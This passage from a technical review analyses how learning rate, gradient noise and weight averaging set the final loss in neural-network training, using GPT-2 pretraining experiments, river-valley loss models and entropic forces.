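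Yaida's second relation, which follows from the average loss being constant, tests the quadratic approximation. If the loss is quadratic, the noise is constant and the steps are small, the average squared length of the full gradient should be proportional to η. For the MNIST network, it was roughly proportional up to η = 0.01, but for the CIFAR-10 network it deviated even near η = 0.001. So with a fixed a and C, the equation for dℓ/dt can describe the CIFAR-10 network only roughly at ordinary learning rates.

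An older test, which Pflug proposed in 1983, uses the product of successive gradients. While the weights are still approaching the minimum, successive gradients tend to point the same way, so their product is positive. In the stationary distribution, the product is negative on average, because noise displaces the weights and the next gradient partly reverses the displacement. *Convergence diagnostics for stochastic gradient descent with constant step size* (2017) combines this test with a rule that halves the learning rate whenever the test detects convergence.

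Pesme, Dieuleveut and Flammarion (2020), in *On Convergence-Diagnostic based Step Sizes for Stochastic Gradient Descent*, proved that Pflug's test is unreliable even on a quadratic, because its signal is too weak. With a = σ_g = 1 and η = 0.01, the average product in the stationary distribution is only −0.005, while individual products vary by about 1. Reducing the statistical error to 0.005 would require averaging over about 40,000 steps, although the thermal loss covers most of the distance to equilibrium in about 50 steps. Pesme and colleagues instead propose a test based on how far the weights have moved, and show that stepwise cuts can match the 1/t rate of the best smooth schedules if each cut comes at the right time.

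### Averaging instead of cooling

Iterate averaging reduces the error without lowering the learning rate. SGD continues at a constant rate, and the final model uses the average of the weights over many steps. The weights still fluctuate as much as before, but their deviations from the minimum largely cancel in the average.

On a single quadratic, the size of the remaining error follows from adding up the updates. Over T steps, the weight moves by −η times the sum of the gradients. Since the weight starts and ends near the minimum, the average gradient must be close to zero. Each gradient is ax + ε, where ε is the noise, so the average position is approximately −1/a times the average noise. Its variance is

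σ_g²/(a²T),

which does not depend on the learning rate. It is also the variance that the fastest cooling schedule reaches after T steps. With a = σ_g = 1 and T = 1,000, both methods leave a loss of about 0.0005, but averaging achieves this without knowing a.

For many weights, Mandt and colleagues derive the covariance of the average as A⁻¹CA⁻¹/(BT), where A is the Hessian and C is now the noise covariance of single examples. The error therefore depends on the total number of examples BT, not on how they are divided into batches. Replacing the learning rate with a matrix does not reduce the error either. They credit this result to Polyak and Juditsky (1992), who proved that no algorithm using only stochastic gradients converges faster.

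The result holds only if the weights have reached their stationary distribution and the average covers many relaxation times. In the two-direction example, averaging 1,000 steps at η = 0.1 leaves a loss of 0.0184 in the direction with sharpness 0.01, because the window is only one relaxation time long. The total loss is 0.0189, slightly lower than for any schedule in the table.

Averaging from the beginning of training would work less well. If a weight starts at distance x₀ from the minimum, that distance contributes about x₀/(ηaT) to the average. This contribution shrinks only as 1/T, whereas the effect of the starting point on the current weight decays exponentially. *A Short Survey of Averaging Techniques in Stochastic Gradient Methods* (2026) describes two common remedies, averaging only over a recent window or averaging with coefficients that decay exponentially for older steps.

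Another error remains if the loss is asymmetric around its minimum. The average gradient is still zero in the stationary distribution, but the average position is shifted towards the side where the loss rises more gently. For small steps, the shift is proportional to η, and averaging for longer does not remove it. Mandt and colleagues note that averaging usually needs a slowly falling learning rate for reasons like this.

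*Through the River* (2025) describes weight averaging in large networks as a way to cancel oscillations across a steep valley while the weights keep moving along it at full speed. The main drawback is the memory needed for a second copy of the weights.

In *When, Where and Why to Average Weights?*, Ajroldi, Orvieto and Geiping (2025) tested weight averaging on seven tasks, including image classification, translation and speech recognition. They added it to NadamW, a relative of Adam, and kept the tuned learning-rate schedule. With averaging, NadamW reached the target performance in an average of 78% of the steps it needed alone. They estimated that averaging saved about 15% of the computing time for the whole set of tasks. Averaging over a window of about 1% of the training run worked best.

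The averaged weights performed much like those from a run with a faster decay, as expected from the quadratic. Their advantage shrank towards the end of training, when the falling learning rate had already removed much of the noise. None of the averaging methods that Ajroldi and colleagues tried could fully replace the decay, and combining averaging with decay gave the best results.

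## GPT-2 pretraining: measuring the loss per unit of learning rate

In language-model pretraining, the final loss rises roughly linearly with the learning rate at the end of the run, as the formula for thermal loss predicts. Liu and colleagues measured the slope on GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million weights, and inferred that the weights fluctuate in about 5 million steep directions. Other experiments support the linear relation, but the count could easily be wrong by a factor of several. Liu and colleagues also argue against lowering the learning rate to zero. Their advice makes sense for a short decay like theirs but not for a long one.

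### The river-valley picture

Language models learn to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a large body of text. Training usually starts with a warmup, in which the learning rate rises from zero. The rate then falls along half a cosine wave, typically to a tenth of its peak. The cosine has to match the length of the run, so results for several lengths require a separate run for each. The warmup-stable-decay (WSD) schedule avoids this by holding the rate at its peak for most of the run and lowering it quickly at the end. A decay can start from any saved point in the stable phase, and the main run can continue from the same point.

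WSD produces an unusual loss curve. During the stable phase, the loss stays above that of a cosine run, but in the decay it drops sharply and often ends lower. Wen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates*, explain this with a landscape shaped like a river valley. The river is a curve along which the gradient points in the flattest direction of the Hessian, and the loss rises steeply to either side. Their simplest example has the form

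L(x, y) = ½ax² − y,

with the valley across x and the river running along y. Each SGD step moves y forward by η, while gradient noise across the valley adds a thermal loss of ησ_g²/4. A high learning rate therefore makes fast progress downriver, but the thermal loss hides part of it until the decay.

Wen and colleagues prove a version of this for many valley directions. They assume a straight river, equal noise in every valley direction and no noise along the river. The expected loss is then the sum of two parts, one that depends on the sum of the learning rates so far and one proportional to the current rate. (They give the second part as ησ_g²/2 per direction, twice the equilibrium value for a quadratic. The larger value is correct as an upper limit for their decay phase, which uses the fastest cooling schedule from the previous section.)

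To look for the valley, they trained GPT-2 small at a constant rate and evaluated the loss on the straight line between the weights after 20 billion and 25 billion tokens. The loss dipped between the two ends, as it would on a line from one side of a valley to the other. In a second run, they lowered the rate over the same 5 billion tokens, and the loss fell smoothly along the line. In *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations*, Hägele, Bakouch and colleagues (2024) found the same smooth fall between checkpoints before and after a decay.

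The sharp drop in loss is weaker evidence for a river valley than the dip is. *The Surprising Agreement Between Convex Optimization Theory and Learning-Rate Scheduling* (Schaipp, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) obtains a similar drop from a general bound for convex losses, without assuming a river or thermal equilibrium.

Wen and colleagues suggest that the valley comes from differences in how predictable tokens are. They built a toy language in which each sentence names a city and then one of its residents. For each city, the sharpnesses at the minimum add up to 1 minus the sum of the squared name probabilities. If 99% of the residents share one name and the rest share another, the sharpnesses add up to 0.02. With two equally common names, they add up to 0.5. So unpredictable tokens create steep directions, and nearly certain ones create flat directions. In the toy language, the stable phase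 mainly taught the predictable tokens, and the decay improved the probabilities of the unpredictable ones.

### Thermal loss under sign descent and Adam

Liu and colleagues trained GPT-2 with Adam, so the SGD formula ησ_g²/4 does not apply. Adam keeps running averages of the gradient and of its square, and divides the first by the square root of the second. If both averages cover only the latest step, only the gradient's sign remains, and Adam reduces to sign descent. On a quadratic of sharpness a, one step is

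x′ = x − η sign(ax + ε),

where ε is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ_g. Squaring both sides and requiring the average of x² to stay constant gives

2⟨x sign(ax + ε)⟩ = η.

If σ_g is much larger than aη, the noise decides most of the signs and the slope only tilts the odds. The average sign at position x is then √(2/π) ax/σ_g. Putting this into the condition gives

σ² = √(π/8) ησ_g/a,

and the thermal loss, ½aσ², is

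√(π/32) σ_g η ≈ 0.313 σ_g η.

The sharpness cancels, so equipartition holds if every direction has the same noise. The thermal loss here is proportional to σ_g, rather than σ_g² as in SGD, because stronger noise makes the sign less reliable but does not lengthen the step.

In the opposite limit, where σ_g is far below aη, the sign is almost always right. The weight moves to the minimum and then jumps back and forth across it, between a distance r on one side and η − r on the other. The average of x² lies between η²/4 and η²/2, depending on r, so the thermal loss lies between aη²/8 and aη²/4. The loss now depends on the sharpness, and halving the learning rate cuts it to a quarter. Liu and colleagues derive a formula that covers both limits by assuming the weights follow a Gaussian distribution, which gives 0.196aη² in this limit. They note that the assumption fails here because the weight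 alternates between only two points. Their formula exceeds the linear law by 3% at aη = 0.1σ_g and by 36% at aη = σ_g.

Liu, Ziyin and Ueda found that the thermal loss under Adam grows as η² even without this limit. Their result is (1 + c)aη²/8 per direction, where c is the ratio of the noise variance to the average squared full gradient. Three of their assumptions differ from the ones behind the linear law:

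- The noise shrinks with the gradient and vanishes at the minimum.
- Adam rescales the whole gradient with one matrix. Real Adam rescales each weight separately, as sign descent does.
- The squared gradient is averaged over the stationary distribution, whereas sign descent uses only the latest gradient.

Only the noise assumption changes the power of η. With a long average of squared gradients and no momentum, Adam acts on a single weight like SGD with a learning rate of η/√⟨g²⟩. If constant noise dominates the gradient, √⟨g²⟩ is σ_g, and the thermal loss is (η/σ_g)σ_g²/4 = ησ_g/4, which is again linear in η. If the noise vanishes at the minimum, √⟨g²⟩ shrinks as the weight approaches it, and the rescaled steps grow until they overshoot at a distance from the minimum proportional to η.

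| Method | Noise | Thermal loss per direction |
|---|---|---|
| SGD | Constant | ησ_g²/4 |
| Sign descent | Constant, σ_g ≫ aη | 0.313ησ_g |
| Sign descent | Constant, σ_g ≪ aη | aη²/8 to aη²/4 |
| Adam, long average | Constant, σ_g ≫ aη | ησ_g/4 |
| Adam, long average | Vanishes at the minimum | (1 + c)aη²/8 |

Language models in pretraining rarely see the same text often enough to memorise it, and many next tokens are inherently uncertain. Some noise therefore remains at the minimum, so the linear law is more plausible for GPT-2.

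The linear law also changes how the thermal loss depends on batch size. Since σ_g is proportional to 1/√B, quadrupling the batch size only doubles the learning rate that gives the same thermal loss. *Straight to Zero* (Bergsma, Dey and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier studies in which the best peak learning rate grew as √B when the rate was lowered linearly to zero, but in proportion to B when the schedule was constant or WSD. The thermal formula explains only the √B result.

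### The slope of 110

Liu and colleagues trained GPT-2 small on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. Each batch contained 480 sequences of 1,024 tokens, so 10,000 steps covered about 4.9 billion tokens, or 40 per weight. The learning rate rose to 0.0006 over 2,000 steps and stayed there for 7,000. Over the last 1,000 steps it fell along a cosine to a final value η_min, which differed between runs. Except at low η_min, the loss on separate validation text followed

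loss = 3.145 + 110 η_min.

Ending training at the peak learning rate of 0.0006 therefore adds 110 × 0.0006 = 0.066 to the loss. In the thermal picture, 110 is the heat capacity of the whole network, with the learning rate η as the temperature.

This slope probably understates the thermal effect somewhat, because a higher final rate also carries the weights further downriver. The learning rates over the whole run add up to 5.1 with decay to zero and 5.4 without decay. If doubling this sum lowered the river's loss by 0.1, for example, the extra progress would offset 0.008 of the thermal loss, and the true slope would be about 124.

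Luo, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Power Law for Loss Curve Prediction Across Learning Rate Schedules*, reduced this problem by comparing runs at equal sums of learning rates. They measured how far each run's loss fell below that of a constant-rate run with the same sum. In a model with 25 million weights, this gap was almost proportional to the drop in learning rate under cosine and several WSD schedules. A straight line explained 99.8% of the variation on average.

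The slope varies between experiments. In one of their runs, cutting the rate from 0.0003 to 0.00009 eventually lowered the loss by about 0.09, a slope of roughly 430.

### Five million valley directions

To turn the slope into a number of directions, Liu and colleagues treat Adam as sign descent. With N valley directions and equal noise in all of them,

0.313 N σ_g = 110.

They estimated from batches that σ_g is about 0.00007, which gives N ≈ 5 million, or 4% of the weights. They regard the remaining directions as flat enough to belong to the river.

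Without the assumption of equal noise, the slope determines only the sum of σ_g over the valley directions, about 350. If the noise in those directions were three times as strong as the estimate, N would be 1.7 million. The noise may also grow with curvature, as it does in image classifiers and in the toy language of Wen and colleagues. In the toy language, the gradient covariance at the minimum equals the Hessian divided by the batch size, so σ_g is proportional to √a. Under sign descent, a direction 100 times as sharp as another would then contribute ten times as much thermal loss.

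The way the loss responds to a sudden drop in the learning rate is indirect evidence on this point. Luo and colleagues found that the loss approaches its new level too slowly for an exponential curve. A power law fitted better, in which the remaining excess shrinks as the sum of subsequent learning rates to the power −β at late times, with β about 0.4. They explain this with a quadratic that has many directions, where the number of directions with sharpness a is proportional to a^(−ν) and their noise variance to a^(−ρ), up to a cutoff at high sharpness. Sharp directions relax first and flat ones later, and together they give

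β = 1 − ν − ρ, with ν between 0 and 1.

If the noise is equal in all directions (ρ = 0), ν = 0.6 matches the observed β. If the noise is proportional to sharpness (ρ = −1), β would be larger than 1. The slow approach therefore suggests that flat directions hold more of the thermal loss than they would if noise were proportional to sharpness. The model describes plain SGD, whereas the runs used AdamW, but repeating the calculation for sign descent also gives β above 1 when noise is proportional to sharpness.

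The choice of formula matters less. Adam normally averages squared gradients over many steps, in which case 0.313 becomes ¼ and the count rises to 6.3 million. Adam's momentum, a running average of the gradients, hardly changes the thermal loss when the steps are small.

The sharpness of the directions also has to lie within a certain range. The linear law requires a to be well below σ_g/η, which is about 0.12 at the peak rate. A direction must also be sharp enough to respond during the decay. Under sign descent, the gap between the thermal loss and its equilibrium value falls to 37% of its size in

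0.63 σ_g/(aη)

steps, or 0.073/a steps at η = 0.0006. A direction with a = 0.002 takes about 36 steps, but one with a = 0.0001 takes 730, and even longer once the rate has fallen. The count therefore covers roughly the directions with sharpness between 0.0001 and 0.1. A longer decay would include flatter directions and might give a larger N for the same network.

Given these uncertainties, 5 million is an order-of-magnitude estimate from one small model. The largest uncertainty is in the noise, so measuring σ_g along the eigenvectors of the Hessian would test the estimate much better than measuring the slope again.

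### Why the loss rose again near zero

The GPT-2 runs reached their lowest loss with a final learning rate of about 0.00005, a twelfth of the peak. Lower final rates gave a higher loss. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the rate falling too quickly for the valley directions to stay in equilibrium, so that the decay was no longer quasi-static. They conclude that decaying to zero is suboptimal and note that their fastest cooling schedule, which falls as 1/t, would take infinitely long to reach zero.

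A single quadratic shows how the result depends on the shape and length of the decay. Sign descent follows the same cooling equation as SGD, with a different relaxation time. If the thermal loss relaxes in 36 steps at the peak rate, the best final rate for a 1,000-step cosine decay is about a twelfth of the peak, as in the experiment. The table shows how much of the original thermal loss remains after decays of two lengths.

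| Decay | After 1,000 steps | After 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine to zero | 25.2% | 5.8% |
| Cosine to 10% of peak | 22.2% | 10.5% |
| Linear to zero | 23.7% | 7.5% |
| Linear to 10% of peak | 25.2% | 12.6% |

For a 1,000-step cosine decay, stopping at 10% of the peak learning rate is better than going to zero. The cosine flattens out at the bottom, so a decay to zero spends its last 100 steps below 2.5% of the peak rate, where the weights barely respond. A linear decay doesn't flatten out, and going to zero is slightly better even over 1,000 steps. Over 10,000 steps, decaying to zero is clearly better for both shapes, because the weights have time to cool and the final rate then limits the loss.

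The predicted penalty for taking the learning rate to zero in the short cosine decay is only 3% of 0.066, or 0.002. Luo and colleagues found a standard deviation of about 0.001 between runs that differed only in their random seed, so several runs per setting would help confirm an effect this small. The calculation also uses only one relaxation time, while real networks have many. But other runs by Liu and colleagues support the idea that the decay was short, since they found hardly any loss from incomplete cooling in decays of at least 3,000 steps.

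### Decaying to zero in longer runs

Bergsma and colleagues compared final learning rates in models with 111 million to 1.7 billion weights, using AdamW and a linear decay that began right after the warmup. In a model with 610 million weights trained on 20 tokens per weight, the lowest loss was 2.571 with decay to zero and 2.591 with decay to 10% of the peak rate, using the best peak rate for each. The advantage of decay to zero grew with the length of training. Decay to zero gave a lower loss at 80 tokens per weight than decay to 10% gave at 200.

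Decay to 10% beat decay to zero when training was very short or the peak rate was low. With 2 tokens per weight, it was better at every peak rate tested on the 111-million-weight model. Such short runs end while there is still much progress to make, so decay to zero loses more by slowing progress than it gains by reducing noise. In the 610-million-weight model, with a low peak rate of 0.00025, decay to 10% reached a loss of 2.710 and decay to zero reached 2.714.

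The GPT-2 runs had 40 tokens per weight, so their length alone would favour decaying the learning rate to zero. But the rate decayed for only a tenth of each run, and its peak may have been too low. In separate runs, Liu and colleagues obtained lower losses with stable rates up to 0.0012, but at 0.0015 training failed numerically in 16-bit arithmetic. Bergsma and colleagues had a similar problem with NanoGPT, the code on which the GPT-2 experiment was based. At the default peak rate, decaying to 10% of the peak worked better than decaying to zero, and raising the peak made training diverge. After they switched from 16-bit to 32-bit arithmetic, training no longer diverged at the higher rate, and decaying to zero gave the lowest loss.

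Luo and colleagues fitted a formula for the loss and used a computer to search for the best schedule. The formula has a term for progress, which depends on the sum of the learning rates, and a term for each drop in the rate, which lowers the loss gradually. Without this delay, the best schedule would stay at the peak rate until the last step and then go to zero. For a model with 400 million weights, the search produced a long stable phase followed by a decay over about 6,000 of the 24,000 steps, ending close to zero and below a twentieth of the peak. This schedule reached a lower final loss than cosine and than WSD schedules with a tuned decay length. Across the model sizes they tested, its loss was more than 0.02 lower than cosine's.

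This advantage came from the shape of the decay as well as the low final rate, since lowering the end of an ordinary WSD schedule to near zero did not close the gap. The optimised rate roughly followed (1 − τ)^1.5, where τ is the fraction of the decay completed. Hägele and colleagues had the best results with 1 − √τ, which beat a linear decay in models with up to 210 million weights. Liu and colleagues cite both shapes in support of their 1/t schedule. Both fall faster at the start than a linear decay, reaching half the peak after 37% and 25% of the decay, respectively, but neither halves the rate immediately, and 1 − √τ reaches zero at the end.

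Hägele and colleagues also found that a cosine decay to zero gave a lower loss than the usual decay to 10%, and matched their best WSD schedule. But when they trained a model with a billion weights on 100 billion tokens, decay to zero gave a slightly lower average score on eight standard benchmarks, 45.88 against 46.26. They suggest that the model's performance levelled off too early with decay to zero. The difference is small, and decay to zero scored higher on three of the benchmarks and lower on the other five. Bergsma and colleagues report that decay to zero improved benchmark scores as well as loss in their longer runs.

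## A valley that narrows or widens along the way

The river-valley formulas for GPT-2 treat the valley's walls as equally steep along its whole length. If the steepness changes, fluctuations across the valley push the weights along the river towards the wider, flatter parts. This push, which physicists call an entropic force, grows with the learning rate, so in a narrowing valley a rate that is too high can stop progress. Researchers have observed such a force in image classifiers, but it seems to be weak in GPT-2 early in training.

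### Where the force comes from

Liu and colleagues study the loss

L(x, y) = c(y) + ½a(y)x²,

where x is the position across the valley and y the position along the river. The floor has height c(y), and the valley has sharpness a(y). The slope along the river is c′(y) + ½a′(y)x². In a narrowing valley a′ is positive, so a displacement to either side pushes the weights back towards the wider part. Because x fluctuates much faster than y moves, y responds to the average of x², which is T/a for small steps and constant noise. The average push is the entropic force,

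−½a′ × T/a = −(T/2) d(log a)/dy.

Together with the slope of the floor, it moves y as if the weights were descending the free energy

F(y) = c(y) + (T/2) log a(y).

By equipartition, the thermal loss is T/2 everywhere along the river, so moving to a flatter part does not lower it. The push towards flatter parts comes entirely from entropy, because x can vary more where the valley is wide. An ideal gas at a fixed temperature pushes a piston outwards in the same way, even though its energy doesn't change as it expands.

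In *Mpemba Effect in Large-Language Model Training Dynamics*, Liu and Hu (2025) obtain the same free energy by summing the Boltzmann probabilities of all x at each y. The toy model in *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* gives T log a, which is twice as large, because it omits a factor of ½. With many valley directions, the logarithms of their sharpnesses add. *Energy-entropy competition and the effectiveness of stochastic gradient descent in machine learning* (2018) already contains such a sum, but its temperature measures how scarce the training data are.

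The averaging is valid only if x relaxes before y moves much. Relaxation takes about 1/(ηa) steps. If the free energy has slope f, y moves about f/a in that time, which changes the sharpness by a fraction fa′/a². This fraction must be far below 1. The learning rate cancels because it speeds up both motions, so lowering it does not make the averaging more accurate.

### How a high learning rate can halt descent

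Suppose that the floor falls at a constant slope c and the sharpness grows as a(y) = exp(ky). The entropic force is then −kησ_g²/4 at every point, and it cancels the pull of the floor at

η* = 4c/(kσ_g²).

Above η*, the weights move back up the river. Each step moves y by η times the net force, so progress is fastest at η*/2. The table uses c = 0.01 and k = σ_g = 1, which gives η* = 0.04. The weights start at a = 1, where the sharpness changes by at most about 1% during one relaxation time.

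| Learning rate η | Pull of the floor | Entropic force | Change in y over 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | −0.0025 | +0.75 |
| 0.02 | 0.01 | −0.0050 | +1.00 |
| 0.03 | 0.01 | −0.0075 | +0.75 |
| 0.04 | 0.01 | −0.0100 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.01 | −0.0125 | −1.25 |

Liu and colleagues call this entropic trapping. For sign descent, the threshold is about 3.2c/(kσ_g).

Descent eventually stops below η* too. The exact spread is wider than the small-step formula predicts, by a factor of 1/(1 − ηa/2) in the variance, so the entropic force grows as the valley narrows. It balances the floor's pull at

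a = (2/η)(1 − η/η*).

At η = 0.02, descent stops at a sharpness of 50, half the stability limit of 2/η. At η = 0.002, it stops at 950, only 5% below the limit.

Liu and colleagues work out a valley whose sharpness grows linearly, a = 1 + |y|, with c = 0.1. The forces balance at two sharpnesses,

a = 1/η ± √(1/η² − σ_g²/(2c)).

The paper labels these roots as positions along the river, but they are values of a. With η = 0.1 and σ_g = 1, the roots are 0.25 and 19.75. Between these values, the floor's pull dominates, so the weights descend until the sharpness reaches 19.75, just below the limit of 20. With σ_g = 3, the roots are 2.6 and 17.4. Weights that start at a sharpness of 3 still descend, stopping at 17.4, but weights that start at 2 slide back to the flattest point. Above σ_g ≈ 4.5 there are no roots, and the weights slide back from any starting point.

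The stop near 2/η is the simplest form of the edge of stability. Liao and colleagues' formula for the gap between the sharpness and 2/η also gives 19.75 here.

Language models show signs of such a limit. *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* (2026) follows a GPT-style model trained with AdamW at a constant learning rate. Its sharpness, adjusted for Adam's rescaling of the steps, rose to the stability threshold and then oscillated around it. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, report that sharpness stays level while the learning rate is stable and rises once the rate decays. They link higher sharpness to a greater loss of general abilities during later fine-tuning. Both findings fit a limit on sharpness that rises as η falls. But the 2/η limit exists even without gradient noise, so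 we can't tell from these findings how much the noise contributes.

Liu and Hu use the free energy to argue for a high learning rate before the decay, by analogy with the Mpemba effect, in which a hot system cools faster than a warm one. For some valleys, the distribution of y at a high learning rate lacks the component that would relax most slowly after the decay. Their calculation assumes that y has reached equilibrium before the decay, which is unlikely in pretraining, where the weights are usually still moving downriver. They offer no simulations or training runs in support.

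### Comparing GPT-2 runs at equal summed learning rate

Entropic forces are hard to measure directly in a large model because they depend on third derivatives of the loss, so Liu and colleagues looked for their effect on progress along the river. In the limit of small steps, the position along the river depends only on the sum of the learning rates, so 1,000 steps at 0.0006 should take the weights as far as 2,000 steps at 0.0003. An entropic force would make these distances differ because it is stronger at the higher rate.

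Liu and colleagues trained GPT-2 at stable rates of 0.0003, 0.0006 and 0.0012, for between 0 and 5,000 steps. Every run then moved to a final rate of 0.0006 over another 3,000 steps, which should equalise the thermal loss. The three validation-loss curves nearly coincided when plotted against the summed learning rate. Lower stable rates gave slightly lower losses, from which they infer that the valley narrows slightly and the entropic force is weak.

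The entropic force may be weak partly because the thermal loss is small. Under sign descent, the force is the thermal loss times −d(log a)/dy. In GPT-2, the thermal loss was about 0.066 at η = 0.0006, so if every valley direction doubled in sharpness, the free energy would rise by 0.066 × log 2, or about 0.046. Early in training, the river's loss probably falls by much more than that over the same stretch.

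The small difference between the curves does not establish that the valley narrows. For the same sum of learning rates, a run at 0.0003 takes four times as many steps as one at 0.0012, so it sees more data and averages out more noise. Flat directions may also keep some of the extra thermal loss from a high stable rate, because 3,000 steps are too few for them to relax. Either effect would give the lower rates a lower loss even in a valley of constant width. The curves could also nearly agree despite strong forces in individual directions, since some directions may widen while others narrow. The runs were also short, and Liu and colleagues note that the force may matter more later in training, when valleys may be sharper.

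Wang, Liu and Chen (2026), in *From Spectra to Joint Schedules in LLM Pre-training*, compared plain SGD runs at equal sums of the learning rate. From one checkpoint, they continued training a 30-million-weight model under 11 schedules. Faster decay gave a lower loss at the same sum, but these runs ended at different learning rates, so differences in thermal loss could explain the result. In a 300-million-weight model, they made B/η follow the same path in two runs, by lowering the learning rate in one and raising the batch size in the other. The loss curves nearly coincided when plotted against the sum. This supports a temperature proportional to η/B, but it does not measure the entropic force, which would be the same in both runs. With Muon, an optimiser that also rescales the gradient, the curves matched only when η² replaced η in both the sum and the ratio.

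### Evidence from later in training

Di Carlo, Goddard and Schwab tested this more directly in *Entropic Confinement*. They trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and found paths of low loss between separate solutions. The loss was nearly constant along most of each path, but the sharpness rose towards the middle. They then placed a network on a path and repeatedly let it take 15 SGD steps before returning it to the nearest point on the path. Returning it after every step would have suppressed the force, because the fluctuations across the path need several steps to build up.

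The networks drifted towards the flatter ends, even where the loss rose slightly near an end. Smaller batches sped up the drift. Higher learning rates did too, even with time measured as η times the number of steps, so larger steps alone don't explain the faster drift. This is good evidence for an entropic force, although it covers only the paths that the search method found.

They also trained pairs of networks that shared their first k epochs and then saw the data in different orders. The loss barrier on the straight line between the two networks disappeared at a smaller k than the bump in sharpness did. Entropic forces may therefore matter more late in training, past the point where the GPT-2 test ended.

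Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?*, found a similar effect of noise in language models with 170 million weights. Late in training, noisier batches of 0.49 million tokens led to wider basins than batches of 7.8 million at the same learning rate. At the very start, however, the sharpness fell steeply after the first update, widening the valley. A valley can therefore widen at one stage and narrow at another, so the slight narrowing inferred from GPT-2 may not hold for a whole run.

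### Finite steps and broken symmetries

Ziyin, Xu and Chuang (2025), in *Neural Thermodynamics*, derive entropic forces without dividing the weights into fast and slow ones. An SGD step follows one gradient for its whole length, although the slope changes on the way. They look for a modified loss on which many tiny steps lead to the same place as one full step on the original loss. To first order, and averaged over mini-batches, it is

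L + (η/4)⟨|g|²⟩,

where g is the mini-batch gradient. They call the extra term an effective entropy and its downhill pull the entropic force. (Itin's shadow loss has a minus sign in front of a similar term because it describes the spread of the weights, whereas this loss describes their path.)

At a minimum of the training loss, the full gradient is zero, so the extra term is η/4 times the total gradient noise. For small steps, this term equals the total thermal loss. If many minima have the same training loss, the force therefore pushes the weights toward those with the least thermal loss.

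In the river-valley model, the extra term gives the same entropic force as averaging over x if the noise variance is proportional to the curvature. With σ_g² = s²a, both forces are −ηs²a′/4. If the noise variance is constant, the forces differ, because the extra term is the same all along the floor and produces no force, whereas averaging over x still gives −(T/2) d(log a)/dy.

The two-weight network with output uvx, whose best product is uv = 2, shows how the entropic force breaks a symmetry. Doubling u and halving v does not change the output, so equally good minima form a continuous curve. Training with infinitesimal steps keeps u² − v² constant, so the starting weights determine which minimum it reaches. With SGD, the gradient noise is s²v² for u and s²u² for v, which totals 5s² at u = 1, v = 2 and 4s² at u = v = √2. The entropic force moves the weights towards this balanced point, so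 where they end up no longer depends on where they started.

Ziyin and colleagues prove that the extra term and weight decay together break every continuous symmetry that changes the length of the weight vector. Discrete symmetries that preserve the length, such as swapping two hidden neurons, remain.

### Gradient balance and equipartition

In deep networks with ReLU activations, which replace negative values with zero, multiplying one layer's weights by a positive number and dividing another's by it leaves the output unchanged. Ziyin and colleagues show that, without weight decay, the average squared gradient, summed over a layer's weights, is the same for every layer at every minimum of the modified loss. The gradients of the weights into and out of each hidden neuron balance in the same way. Weight decay instead favours layers with the same sum of squared weights, so training with it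 ends in a compromise between balanced gradients and balanced weights.

In a two-layer ReLU network, the imbalance shrank as the extra term fell and was unrelated to the loss. Gradients also grew in ResNet-18 after a tenfold cut in the learning rate, which the researchers say only the modified loss can explain. But after such a cut, weight decay also enlarges the gradients by shrinking the weights of normalised layers.

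Gradient balance has been called an equipartition theorem, with the squared gradient treated as a temperature. It equalizes the totals of layers, whereas the equipartition of thermal loss gives each direction an equal share. If one layer has 1,000 weights and another has 10, gradient balance gives both the same total squared gradient, so the average squared gradient per weight is 100 times as large in the small layer. With an equal share per direction, the large layer would have 100 times the small layer's total. Gradient balance also depends on the activation function. If each neuron raises its input to the power d, the balanced totals of neighbouring layers differ by a factor of d.

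SGD's bias toward small gradient fluctuations can even lead to sharper minima. In a two-layer linear network with two outputs, the minimum with the least gradient noise is also the flattest if both labels are equally noisy. If one label has 100 times the noise variance of the other, that minimum's predicted total sharpness is 2.3 times the lowest possible value. The weights leading to the output with the less noisy label can grow without adding much gradient noise, but this growth makes the minimum sharper.

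In *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?*, Xu, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) extended this result to deeper linear networks and found the same trend in nonlinear ones, including transformers. When they switched from SGD to full-batch gradient descent, the drift towards sharper solutions stopped, which is evidence that gradient noise causes it. Language models may be prone to this effect because some tokens are much less predictable than others.
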